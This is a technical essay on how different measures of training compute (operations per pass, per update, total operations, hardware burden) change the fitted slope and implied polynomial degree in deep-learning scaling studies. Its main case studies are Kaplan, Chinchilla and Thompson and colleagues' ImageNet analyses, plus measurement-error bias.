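With a fixed dataset and a fixed number of epochs, every model processes the same number of examples. Total operations are then proportional to operations per pass, so γ is 1 and the choice of measure doesn't affect the slope. Image classifiers trained on one standard dataset come close to this. In OpenAI's counts for its 2018 study, the number of examples differed by less than a factor of two between AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, while operations per pass differed by a factor of up to 21. Comparing AlexNet with VGG gives a γ of 1.07, and comparing AlexNet with ResNet gives 0.89. A degree of 12 for total operations would therefore become 12.9 or 10.7 for operations per pass.

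Operations per update also have a γ of 1 in this case if the batch size stays the same. If developers use larger batches for larger models, γ rises above 1. For example, if the total grows 100-fold and the batch size 4-fold, operations per update grow 400-fold, so γ is 1.3 and the degree is 15.6.

Language-model developers can usually get more text, so they must decide how much of their extra compute to spend on it. Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well before the loss levels off. Under their rule, model size grows as C^0.73 and batch size as C^0.24, so the number of updates grows only as C^0.03. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives their exponent for data as 0.271, which agrees with the sum of the batch-size and update exponents. For operations per pass, γ is 0.73. For operations per update, it is 0.73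 + 0.24 = 0.97, so this measure is almost interchangeable with total operations for models trained under this rule.

DeepMind's Chinchilla study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each as about C^0.5. If the batch size grows as the square root of the data, it grows as C^0.25, and γ for operations per update is 0.75.

| How models grow | γ, per pass | γ, per update | Degree, per pass | Degree, per update | Degree, total |
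|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, epochs and batch size | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kaplan's rule | 0.73 | 0.97 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 12 |
| Chinchilla rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The per-update figure in the last row is the least certain, because it depends on how developers choose their batch sizes. The exponents of 0.38 to 0.69 in Schaipp's comparison give per-update degrees from 8.3 to 10.1. If every developer used the same batch size, the per-update degree would equal the per-pass degree of 6.

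Experiments on molecules support the per-pass figure. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. For four architectures, they fitted the loss as a function of model size and amount of data. In all four, the best allocation of compute increased model size and data in roughly equal proportion, as in the Chinchilla study.

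If the loss falls as N^(−a) when model size N is the bottleneck and as D^(−b) when data D is, it falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)) when the developer divides compute C optimally between the two. The best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)), so along this optimal path the loss falls with operations per pass with exponent a. For the architecture with no built-in knowledge of symmetry, a was 0.28, compared with an exponent of 0.146 for total operations. For the architecture with the most, the exponents were 0.82 and 0.39. In both cases, measuring operations per pass instead of total operations roughly doubles the exponent and so roughly halves the implied degree.

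### How counting contributed to the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The difference between Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.5 comes partly from how the two studies counted model size and compute, rather than from how networks learn. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of both counts, while the Chinchilla study included them. These tables grow only with the width of the model, so leaving them out reduces the measured size of small models by a much larger fraction than that of large ones.

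The size of this effect can be estimated from models that Ferbach and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters. If compute C is six times parameters times tokens, model size grows as C^0.5 by construction. Recalculating model size and compute without the vocabulary gives an exponent of 0.69 between the two smallest models (46 million and 70 million parameters) and 0.52 between the two largest (1.4 billion and 2.6 billion). About 85% of the smallest model's parameters are in the vocabulary tables. The effect is especially strong here because these models store separate tables for input and output.

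A researcher who studied only small models and left vocabulary parameters out of the count could therefore get an exponent close to Kaplan's, even if the models followed the Chinchilla rule exactly. Pearce and Song argued in 2024 that this combination explains much of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), by Porian and colleagues, tested the explanation by training models. They identified three causes:

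- Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the operations in the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary.
- They used too long a warm-up, the period at the start of training when the weight changes gradually get larger. The same warm-up takes up a larger share of a short run, so it did the most harm to small models.
- They didn't tune the batch size and other training settings separately for each model size.

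With all three problems present, the best model size grows as about C^0.88. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.73 because they noticed that their batches were too large for the small models and corrected for this theoretically. When Porian and colleagues reintroduced the first two problems but tuned the settings, their results agreed very closely with the corrected rule, including its prediction of 1.3 billion parameters for a budget of one petaflop/s-day. After fixing all three problems, they got an exponent of about 0.50.

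The operation count and the warm-up together therefore explain the gap between 0.50 and 0.73, and poorly tuned settings explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.88. A study that set γ to 0.88 would convert a degree of 12 on total operations into a per-pass degree of 10.6, whereas setting γ to 0.50 would give 6.

Even without these problems, the exponent depends on how researchers fit it. Ferbach and colleagues cite the Gemstones study of models with varied width and depth, in which different fits gave exponents from 0.46 to 0.80. In the example, that range gives per-pass degrees from 5.5 to 9.6.

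The rule of six operations per parameter per token can cause similar errors outside ordinary language models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared methods for predicting the best model size at 20 times the largest compute budget used for the fit. The parametric method from the Chinchilla study, which fits a loss formula and then uses the rule of six to find the best division of compute, worked for language models but failed for models that match images with text. Fitting a power law directly to the best model size at each budget worked for both. *ScAn-Bench* deliberately kept the rule of six for both kinds of model, so the failure shows the risk of applying the original formula unchanged. A better operation count might fix it.

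### Three formulas for total operations

Even when two researchers both intend to count total operations, their formulas can give different slopes. Ferbach and colleagues fitted the loss of the same language models to compute from the formulas 6P, M (which adds attention) and 6N (which adds the vocabulary instead). The fitted curve was

**loss = a + e × C^(−f)**

where a is a floor that the loss would approach with unlimited compute. The exponent f describes how quickly the loss above that floor shrinks.

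These results provide a check on the conversion rule. Between the smallest and largest models, total operations grow about 19,000-fold under 6P, 11,500-fold under M and 5,400-fold under 6N. Dividing the logarithm of each growth factor by the logarithm of the 6P factor gives γ = 0.95 for M and 0.87 for 6N. The "predicted" column shows the 6P exponent divided by these values.

| Formula | Fitted exponent | Predicted from the 6P result | Implied degree |
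|---|---|---|---|
| 6P | 0.065 | | 15.4 |
| M | 0.069 | 0.069 | 14.5 |
| 6N | 0.074 | 0.075 | 13.5 |

The predictions are within 0.001 of the fitted values, even though the formulas aren't related by an exact power law and the fitted floors differ slightly. The first and last exponents come from the same training runs, but halving the loss above the floor takes about 43,000 times as much compute under the first and 12,000 times as much under the last.

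The assumed floor affects the estimate more than the formula does. Ferbach and colleagues used 6N throughout and refitted the curve with different limits on how high the floor could be. The exponent ranged from 0.048 with a floor near zero to 0.074 with a floor of about 1.05, so the degree ranged from 20.8 to 13.5. The floor also explains much of the variation between published results. The same researchers found exponents of about 0.05 in nearly all the studies that assumed no floor, whichever formula the study used. The Chinchilla study's exponent of 0.154 is higher, but it applies only to the loss above a floor of 1.69. Fitting its data without a floor also gives about 0.05.

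A single power law may not be adequate. A curve with two power-law terms, one steep and one gradual, fitted the 6N results better. For ordinary training with AdamW, a standard update rule, the steep exponent fell from 0.211 under 6N to 0.125 under 6P, while the gradual exponent rose slightly, from 0.030 to 0.034. The choice of formula therefore matters most for small models. For extrapolation to large models, it matters more whether one exponent describes the whole range.

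### Small models trained on more data

Many developers now train models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the number of training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022 in language models with downloadable weights. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

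The following figures come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
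| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

Reflection's Beam, from 2026, continues the trend with about 1,000 tokens per active parameter in pretraining.

Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B use about the same number of operations per token in a forward pass, but Llama 3 trained on 7.5 times as many tokens. On a graph of error against operations per pass, Llama 3 would sit directly below Llama 2, as if its improvement had taken no extra compute. DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters as Chinchilla but used roughly six times as many total operations. Between those two models, γ is about −0.36, and a line through them would suggest that more compute per pass makes models worse.

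Two growth rates give an estimate of γ for the trend as a whole. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4- to 5-fold per year up to May 2024. If compute grows 4.5-fold per year and tokens per active parameter grow 3.1-fold, the number of active parameters grows by √(4.5/3.1), or about 1.2-fold, and data grows about 3.7-fold. For operations per pass, γ is then log(1.2)/log(4.5), or about 0.12, which reduces a degree of 12 to 1.5. Halving the error would then seem to take less than three times the compute.

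Operations per update are less misleading because the batch size captures some of the growth in data. If batch size grows as the square root of the data, γ is 0.56 and the degree is 6.7, which is still far below 12.

These calculations are rough because the growth rates come from different groups of models. The compute trend covers notable AI systems of all kinds, many of them closed, while the data trend covers only language models with open weights. The per-pass degree is also sensitive to the compute growth rate, rising from 1.1 at 4-fold annual growth to 1.8 at 5-fold. If compute grew more slowly than 3.1-fold per year, models would shrink and γ would be negative.

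The estimate of γ also depends on the sample. Epoch AI's table lists active parameters and total operations for 33 models released between March 2022 and July 2025. Regressing log(active parameters) on log(total operations) across all of them gives γ = 0.41, more than three times the value from the annual trends. The table includes small and large models from the same year, and the larger ones generally took more compute. The annual trends instead compare typical models from one year to the next, which removes most of that relationship.

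R² in this sample is only 0.59. Ignoring the scatter, a degree of 12 on total operations would become 4.9 on operations per pass. Accounting for the scatter gives 8.3, the degree we would expect a regression to find if error depended only on total operations. Error also depended on algorithms, which improved between 2022 and 2025, but the example shows how much a per-pass estimate can change even when the effect of compute stays the same.

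For mixture-of-experts models, the trend also depends on counting only active parameters. Kimi K2 was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but 15.5 per total parameter, so using the total would put it below the ratio that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

### Updates and operations in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues directly compared several measures. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles, in which the model picks the one statement that follows from a list of facts and rules. They controlled each puzzle's depth, meaning the number of reasoning steps in its proof. For each depth, they recorded how many updates the model needed to get 90% of new puzzles right.

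The number of updates grew as a power of depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for puzzles that used only "if–then" rules. The exponent rose to 2.60 as the puzzles added "and", "not", "or" and finally rules that apply to everyone. These exponents describe how compute grows with performance, so they behave like implied degrees rather than slopes. The conversion rule also applies here, with γ equal to the exponent for updates divided by the exponent for operations.

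| Rules in the puzzles | Exponent, updates | Exponent, operations | Exponent, GPU-hours | γ for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If–then only | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 0.74 |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 2.62 | 2.61 | 0.81 |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 3.12 | 3.09 | 0.83 |

For the hardest puzzles, doubling the depth takes about 6 times as many updates but almost 9 times as many operations. Every update used the same number of examples, so the difference comes from the length of the text. Deeper puzzles have longer prompts, and the model writes longer answers as the puzzles get harder and as training goes on.

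Wang and colleagues prefer to count updates for this reason. They want to know how quickly the model learns and regard the length of prompts and answers as a separate influence that would obscure the result. This is reasonable for comparing kinds of logic, especially because the broad ranking of the puzzles is the same on every measure. But processing the longer text takes compute, so a developer planning a budget needs the exponent for operations or GPU-hours.

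The choice of compute measure also affects finer comparisons. Adding "not" raises the exponent for updates from 1.67 to 1.77 but leaves the exponent for operations at 2.26. Because γ varies from 0.73 to 0.83, a correction worked out on one kind of puzzle would be slightly wrong for another.

The exponents for GPU-hours are within 0.14 of those for operations, which suggests that utilisation didn't change much with depth. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues ran some of the training on different hardware and left those runs out of the GPU-hour fits.

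### Operations and hours

Training time follows the same conversion rule. On a fixed set of processors, hours are proportional to total operations divided by utilisation. If utilisation is the same for every model, γ is 1 and the slopes are equal. If utilisation grows as C^u, hours grow as C^(1−u), so γ is 1 − u.

For example, suppose utilisation rises from 15% for the smallest models to 30% for the largest, which use 1,000 times as many operations. Then u is log(2)/log(1,000), or about 0.1, and a degree of 12 on operations becomes 10.8 on hours. The degree is lower because the larger models use the hardware more efficiently, and a regression on hours includes this gain in the return to compute. If large models have lower utilisation, perhaps because they run across many processors, the degree on hours is above 12.

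Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted their molecular networks on both training time and the theoretical number of operations. They were concerned that networks with built-in knowledge of symmetry often use GPUs less efficiently, so operation counts would understate the GPU time these networks need. They trained all the models on the same type of GPU, with one GPU per run.

When compute was measured in operations, the exponents were 0.142 for the network without built-in symmetry, 0.173 and 0.255 for two intermediate designs, and 0.403 for the most symmetric design. The corresponding degrees are 7.0, 5.8, 3.9 and 2.5. The fits on GPU-hours also support the general conclusion that performance improves faster with compute in the more symmetric designs, so low utilisation doesn't account for their advantage.

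A constant difference in efficiency between architectures couldn't have changed these exponents, because it only shifts a design's line sideways. The shift does change where the lines cross, so it matters when choosing between designs at a given budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's hours also include time spent loading data, recording results and periodically testing the model on new molecules. If these tasks take a smaller share of the time in larger runs, they make the slope on hours steeper, as rising utilisation does.

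## One study measured several ways: ImageNet, 2020 and 2022

Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso published *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2020 and revised it heavily in 2022. In the 2020 version, the implied polynomial degree for image classification was 9, which means that halving the error takes 512 times the compute. In the 2022 version, the degree was 12.1, which raises the multiple to about 4,400. The two versions also measured compute differently. Both circulate under the same title, so a citation without the year is ambiguous.

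Most of the study's evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to CodeSOTA's leaderboard *ImageNet-1K*. The study's measure of performance is top-1 error, the share of test photographs for which the model's top prediction differs from the label.

### What each version counted

In 2020, Thompson and colleagues used both operations per pass and hardware burden, because some papers reported the information needed for one and some for the other. They considered hardware burden less precise because it depends on how efficiently the software uses the processors. But few papers outside image classification gave enough detail to count operations, so hardware burden was the only measure they could use for the other tasks.

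The regression tables in the 2020 version label the first measure "Computation per Network Update". The label is misleading because the main text defines the measure as the operations in a single pass, and adds that one could also use multiply-adds or the number of parameters. None of these depends on the batch size, whereas computation per update does. The 2020 version therefore tested operations per pass, and neither version tested operations per update.

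Some of the per-pass figures are estimates. When a paper gave only the number of parameters, the researchers estimated the number of operations from a line fitted to models for which they knew both. Parameter counts predict operations poorly in convolutional networks, so these estimates could be far off for individual models.

In 2022, Thompson and colleagues replaced operations per pass with total training operations, which they call "network operations". The new measure better suits their argument about the cost of training, because that cost depends on the whole run. They kept hardware burden and described it as their main metric.

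| Version and measure | ImageNet models | Degree | 95% interval | R² | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, operations per pass | 51 | 9 | 7–13.9 | 0.43 | 500× |
| 2020, hardware burden | 13 | 14 | about 8–50 | 0.45 | 16,000× |
| 2022, total operations | 80 | 12.1 | 10.6–14.1 | 0.71 | 4,400× |
| 2022, hardware burden | 104 | 10.8 | 9.5–12.3 | 0.70 | 1,800× |

The interval for hardware burden in 2020 follows from the published F statistic of 9.06. It includes all three other estimates and is wide because the regression had only 13 models.

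In the main text of the 2022 version, the degree for total operations is 12.5, and halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute. The regression table gives the degree as 12.1. The difference apparently comes from rounding the slope from −0.082 to −0.08 before inverting it, which raises the compute for each halving by about 30%.

The researchers also tried an exponential relationship between compute and performance, which fitted somewhat worse than a power law in both versions. For total operations, its R² was 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the power law. Adding a time trend to account for better algorithms raised the 2022 degree to 15.5.

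### Why the rise from 9 to 12 doesn't isolate the measure

The degree rose by a third between the two versions, but we can't attribute the rise to the change of measure alone. The sample also grew from 51 models to 80, and the best error rate in the study fell from 11.5% to 9.0%. We would expect the change of measure to raise the degree if developers of larger networks also trained them for longer.

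Chance could also explain the difference. The 2022 estimate of 12.1 lies inside the 2020 interval of 7 to 13.9. If we treat the samples as independent, the two slopes differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. This test is rough because the samples probably share many models.

Thompson and colleagues used hardware burden for four benchmarks in both versions of their study. Comparing the versions shows how much a degree can change even when the measure stays the same.

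| Benchmark | Task | Degree in 2020 (models) | Degree in 2022 (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 14 (13) | 10.8 (104) |
| MS COCO | Finding objects in photographs | about 50 (33) | 16.0 (20) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answering questions about a text | 7.7 (16) | 10.5 (12) |
| CoNLL 2003 | Finding names in a text | about 50 (13) | 37.2 (12) |

The degree for object detection fell by two-thirds. Part of the change for question answering may come from the scoring, because the 2020 regression used a score that gives partial credit and the 2022 regression used exact matches. Even so, each of these degrees changed by more than a fifth with no change in the definition of compute. A new sample could easily produce the change from 9 to 12.1 on ImageNet.

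In both versions, Thompson and colleagues also ran a quantile regression, which estimates the line for the 10% most efficient models instead of the average model. Its degree was 11 for operations per pass in 2020 and 11.9 for total operations in 2022. If the switch of measure were the main cause of the shift in the average, we might expect it to affect the most efficient models about as much. Their degree changed much less, which suggests that the average moved partly because of which other models were in the sample.

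For the measure to explain the whole shift, total operations would have to grow considerably faster than operations per pass, with a γ of 0.74 or lower by the conversion rule. OpenAI's counts for three early ImageNet classifiers gave values between 0.89 and 1.07. Later models often had extra training on other images, which would lower γ, so the measure may well account for some of the shift, but we can't tell how much from the published results.

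### The comparison with EfficientNet

One comparison in the 2022 version seems to offer a way to separate the effect of the measure from that of the sample. Thompson and colleagues compared the whole field with four families of image classifiers, each available in several sizes. They used operations per pass because the families' developers hadn't published enough information to calculate total operations. The degree was 12.3 for EfficientNet, a 2019 family, and 12.2 for the field.

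The field's degree is thus almost the same for operations per pass (12.2) as for total operations (12.1). This may be because ImageNet's training set is fixed, and with the same images and a similar number of epochs, γ is 1. If so, the per-pass degree rose from 9 to 12.2 between the two versions with no change in the measure, and the new sample explains the entire rise.

However, 12.2 is also 1 divided by 0.082, the rounded slope for total operations. The researchers may have reused their main result for the field instead of fitting a new line. In that case, the passage compares a per-pass degree for EfficientNet with a total-operations degree for the field, and it gives no evidence about the effect of the measure.

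Mixing the measures this way would do little harm for models trained only on ImageNet, but it would matter more for the models with the lowest error. CoCa, which held the record in the 2022 version, is an image-text model that its developers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its total training operations include a great deal of pretraining that its operations per pass don't reflect.

The comparison exists partly because of a dispute about method. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the 2020 version, *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the writer Gwern objected that the researchers had collected scattered results from the literature and ignored controlled experiments, in which one team scales a fixed design. When another commenter pointed out that the paper does discuss such experiments, Gwern replied that only the version posted two years later did.

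In that later version, Thompson and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that controlled experiments usually start from a good model and make it smaller, so a steep slope may only mean that the small versions are bad. Their extreme example is a model that becomes useless if its training is one operation shorter. It would appear to gain enormously from compute, although adding more compute would not improve it.

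Thompson and colleagues' real example is NASNet, a model family with a degree of 5.3. If its slope continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. Nobody had built such a model, which they take as a sign that the slope doesn't continue.

This is a good reason not to extrapolate from NASNet, but the field-wide slope doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the models on that line also differ in design, data and training method. A controlled experiment is better for predicting what happens when a developer enlarges a particular model, while the field-wide line describes how much compute went with lower error in practice. EfficientNet is reassuring because it stays close to the best known results at most levels of compute and has nearly the same slope as the field.

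### Two-thirds of the hardware figures came from operation counts

The two degrees in the 2022 version, 12.1 and 10.8, roughly agree, but they are less separate than they seem. Only 36 of the ImageNet models had enough information to calculate hardware burden, 80 had enough for total operations, and 11 had enough for both, yet the regression on hardware burden includes 104 models.

Thompson and colleagues filled the gap by conversion. They used the models with both figures to fit a line that predicts hardware burden from total operations:

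**log(hardware burden) = c + k × log(total operations)**

The fit was good (R² = 0.84), and they then applied it to models for which they had only operation counts. At least 68 of the 104 hardware figures (65%) must therefore have been converted from operation counts.

For a converted model, hardware burden adds no information. The conversion shifts and stretches the horizontal axis. This multiplies the degree by k but leaves the scatter around the line unchanged. The two R² values (0.70 and 0.71) are therefore nearly equal mostly because they describe the same fit.

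The conversion also adds uncertainty that the published interval of 9.5 to 12.3 doesn't include, because that interval was calculated as if the researchers had measured the converted models' hardware burden. With 11 models and an R² of 0.84, the 95% interval for k extends about a third above and below the estimate. If the estimate were exactly 1, a degree of 12.1 for total operations could become anything from about 8 to 16 for the converted models.

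The object-detection result has a similar weakness. Of its 20 models, 13 had hardware data and seven had operation counts, but none had both. The researchers converted the seven operation counts with the line from ImageNet, although object detection may use hardware more or less efficiently than photo classification does. The regressions for question answering and named-entity recognition needed no conversion, but they have only 12 models each.

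There is a way to check whether the two ImageNet lines are compatible, because together they imply a utilisation, which can't exceed 100%. The published equations, with logarithms to base 10, are

**log(error) = −0.629 − 0.082 × log(total operations / AlexNet's total)**

**log(1/error) = −1.111 + 0.093 × log(hardware burden).**

If AlexNet took 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, as OpenAI counted, an error rate of 9% corresponds to about 6 × 10²² operations and a hardware burden of about 1.6 × 10²³. This implies a utilisation of 38%, which is quite normal. Using the published degrees instead of the rounded slopes gives 28%.

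Extending both lines to 5% error raises the implied utilisation to between 60% and 90%. The lines cross between 3% and 5% error, and beyond that point the processors would have to exceed their rated speed. The crossing point is uncertain because it depends on rounded coefficients and on the count for AlexNet. But the two lines can't both hold indefinitely, so a forecaster can't use them interchangeably to describe the same future training runs.

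### What each degree implies for 5% error

A forecaster projects the compute needed for a lower error rate by dividing the current error by the target and raising this ratio to the power of the degree. Both versions give projections for a 5% target, the 2020 version starting from 11.5% (a ratio of 2.3) and the 2022 version from 9% (a ratio of 1.8).

| Version and measure | Degree | Compute to reach 5%, relative to the starting model |
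|---|---|---|
| 2020, operations per pass | 9 | 1,800× |
| 2020, hardware burden | 14 | 116,000× |
| 2022, total operations | 12.1 | 1,200× |
| 2022, hardware burden | 10.8 | 570× |

The published multipliers are 10⁵ in 2020 and 567 in 2022, so both come from hardware burden rather than from the degree that each version emphasises in its main discussion. The 2020 multiplier was about 60 times what the per-pass degree implied, and the 2022 multiplier was about half what the degree for total operations implied.

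The mismatch carried over into a popular account, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021). In it, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues wrote that compute requirements had grown with at least the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes more than 500 times the resources. They also wrote that training a model with 5% error would take 10¹⁹ billion operations and cost $100 billion.

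The first claim uses operations per pass, while the second matches the 2020 projection from hardware burden. The starting model in that projection costs about $1 million, so the ninth power gives a cost of about $1.8 billion for a model with 5% error, far below the $100 billion figure.

That article also compares AlexNet with NASNet-A, a 2018 model that halved AlexNet's error rate using more than 1,000 times as much computing. This comparison implies a degree of about 10 or more. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in computing, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

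Between the two versions, the projected compute for a 5% error rate fell a hundredfold, from about 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ operations of hardware capacity, and the projected cost fell from $100 billion to $1 billion. The multiplier fell even more, by a factor of about 200, because the 2022 projection started from a better model. At degree 14, starting from a 9% error rate instead of 11.5% reduces the multiplier by a factor of 31. The lower degree in the 2022 projection reduces it by a further factor of 6.6.

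The revision also changed the error rate used to illustrate carbon emissions. In the 2021 article, training a model with 5% error would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarises a talk in which Manso used the same comparison for a model with 3% error. The 2022 equation gives a hardware burden of about 2 × 10²⁸ for 3% error, close to the 2020 projection for 5%.

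In the 2022 version, the choice between total operations and hardware burden changes the multiplier by a factor of about two. Sampling error has a larger effect, since the interval for total operations, from 10.6 to 14.1, gives multipliers from about 500 to 4,000.

The assumed shape of the curve affects the projections even more. Thompson and colleagues also projected from an exponential relationship, which fits the data about as well. With that curve, the projected compute rises from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations for 5% error, and from 10³³ to 10⁹² for 1% error. They present the projections as a measure of how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and don't expect anyone to train models with that much compute.

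### The theoretical minimum of degree 4

Both versions compare their estimates with a theoretical lower bound of degree 4. The argument has two parts:

- Thompson and colleagues assume that a network has at least as many parameters as training examples. Training cost is proportional to parameters times examples, so with n examples it grows at least as n².
- Statistical learning theory implies that a typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) falls at best as 1/√n. Improving performance by a factor of p therefore takes at least p² times as many examples.

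Together these give at least (p²)², or p⁴, times the compute. Halving the error would take at least 16 times as much compute, compared with 4,400 times at degree 12.1. Thompson and colleagues see this gap as a reason for hope, because researchers may still find much more efficient methods.

The bound applies to computation over the whole training run, so it can be compared with total operations but not with operations per pass. In the argument, the number of parameters grows only as n, or p², so if operations per pass are proportional to parameters, their minimum degree is 2. The 2020 version compared a per-pass degree of 9 with a minimum of 4, which made the field look closer to the theoretical limit than a like-for-like comparison would have.

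The bound may also not fit ImageNet well. The mathematics covers root mean squared error and smooth measures averaged over examples, whereas top-1 error counts each answer as right or wrong. In 2020, the researchers argued that the two kinds of measure are similar enough because both average errors over the data. The argument for the bound also assumes that developers improve their models by adding data, but most ImageNet classifiers used the same training images. And it doesn't carry over to language models trained by the Chinchilla rule, which use about 20 training tokens per parameter.

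### ImageNet error since 2022

If ImageNet error had continued to fall along its trend over time, models would have reached 5% error by now. The 2021 article projected 5% in 2025, while Manso's 2024 talk projected 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029. Manso used the trend to argue that a chart of error over time leaves out the growth in computing that produced the decline.

The CodeSOTA leaderboard still listed CoCa first on ImageNet in April 2026, with 91.0% accuracy, or 9.0% error. Another leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*, dates that result to May 2022. Leaderboards can miss new results, but if these are right, the record error rate is the same as when Thompson and colleagues made their second projection.

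This doesn't show that compute was the obstacle. The 2022 projection was that reaching 5% error would take a hardware burden of about 10²⁶ operations. Reflection's Beam, a language model from 2026, used about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and its main reinforcement learning campaign combined. Training at the projected scale is therefore possible, but the projection remains untested because there is no sign that anyone has used that much compute to classify ImageNet photographs.

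Developers have little reason to try, because many of the remaining errors are in the labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an estimate that 6% of the validation labels are wrong, and a study of 269 categories, mostly wild animals, that put the share at 12%. Annotators relabelled 625 of the 1,000 categories for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). About 5% of the images had no correct label among ImageNet's categories, and roughly 40% had more than one.

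A model that always recognised the right object would still be marked wrong on such images. It could get below 5% error only by predicting some of the wrong labels, which is possible because large models tend to learn systematic labelling errors. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), label noise also makes the ranking of models unstable. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most widely reported measure in image recognition.

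Label errors also undermine the extrapolation. A straight line on logarithmic axes has no floor, so it gives a finite amount of compute for any error rate above zero. But suppose bad labels cause 4 percentage points of error that no amount of training can remove. Going from 9% to 5% then means cutting the avoidable error from 5 points to 1, a factor of 5 instead of 1.8. At degree 10.8, that would take about 35 million times the compute instead of 570 times. This isn't a forecast, because refitting the line with such a floor would also change the degree, but the assumption about labels matters far more here than the choice between total operations and hardware burden.

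## Measurement error and missing reports

A researcher who fits a line to published models usually has to estimate how much compute each one used, and some of the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. When compute is the predictor, random errors in these estimates make the fitted line flatter. Many people assume that such errors have no effect on a regression because they average out to zero, according to *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, a paper for medical researchers.

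### Why noise flattens the line

The models that seem to have used the most compute include some whose compute the researcher overestimated. These models perform only as well as their true compute allows, so they raise the average error rate at the right-hand end of the graph. At the left-hand end, models whose compute the researcher underestimated lower the average error rate. A line through both ends is therefore flatter than the true line, and the implied degree is too high.

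A least-squares slope is the covariance of log(error rate) and log(compute), divided by the variance of log(compute). Noise that is unrelated to anything else doesn't change the covariance on average, but it adds its own variance to the denominator:

**estimated slope = true slope × variance of true log compute / (variance of true log compute + error variance)**

Here "error variance" means the variance of the noise in log compute. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto derive the same formula and call the fraction the reliability of the measurement. The implied degree therefore equals the true degree divided by the reliability.

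Unlike noise in the performance scores, noise in the compute estimates biases the slope. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) points out that this bias remains even with infinitely many data points.

### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three confidence levels, each with a 90% interval. An estimate is "Confident" (within a factor of 3) if the developer reported all the details, or if Epoch AI had to guess only the utilisation and chose a value in the usual range. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, is "Likely" (within a factor of 10), because its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format, which could change the total by a factor of 4. The estimate for GPT-4 is "Speculative" (within a factor of 31), because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of its hardware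 and training time.

In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. A factor of 10 is 1 on a log10 scale, so the standard deviation of the noise is 1/1.645, or 0.61, and its variance is 0.37. If true log10 compute has a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The table repeats this calculation for each band, with a true degree of 12.

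| Confidence level | 90% interval | Reliability | Apparent degree | Apparent compute to halve the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | | 1 | 12 | 4,100× |
| Confident | ±3 times | 0.92 | 13.0 | 8,200× |
| Likely | ±10 times | 0.73 | 16.4 | 89,000× |
| Speculative | ±31 times | 0.55 | 21.9 | 3.8 million× |

The same noise distorts results more when the sample covers a narrower range of compute. With "Likely" estimates, a true degree of 12 appears as 13.1 if true log10 compute has a standard deviation of 2, but as 29.7 if the standard deviation is 0.5. A study of one year's leading models therefore needs much more accurate compute figures than a study of several decades.

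The table may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, Epoch AI assigns each confidence level according to the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size. If a developer reports a model's compute but is vague about its dataset size, the model gets a wider band than its compute figure warrants.

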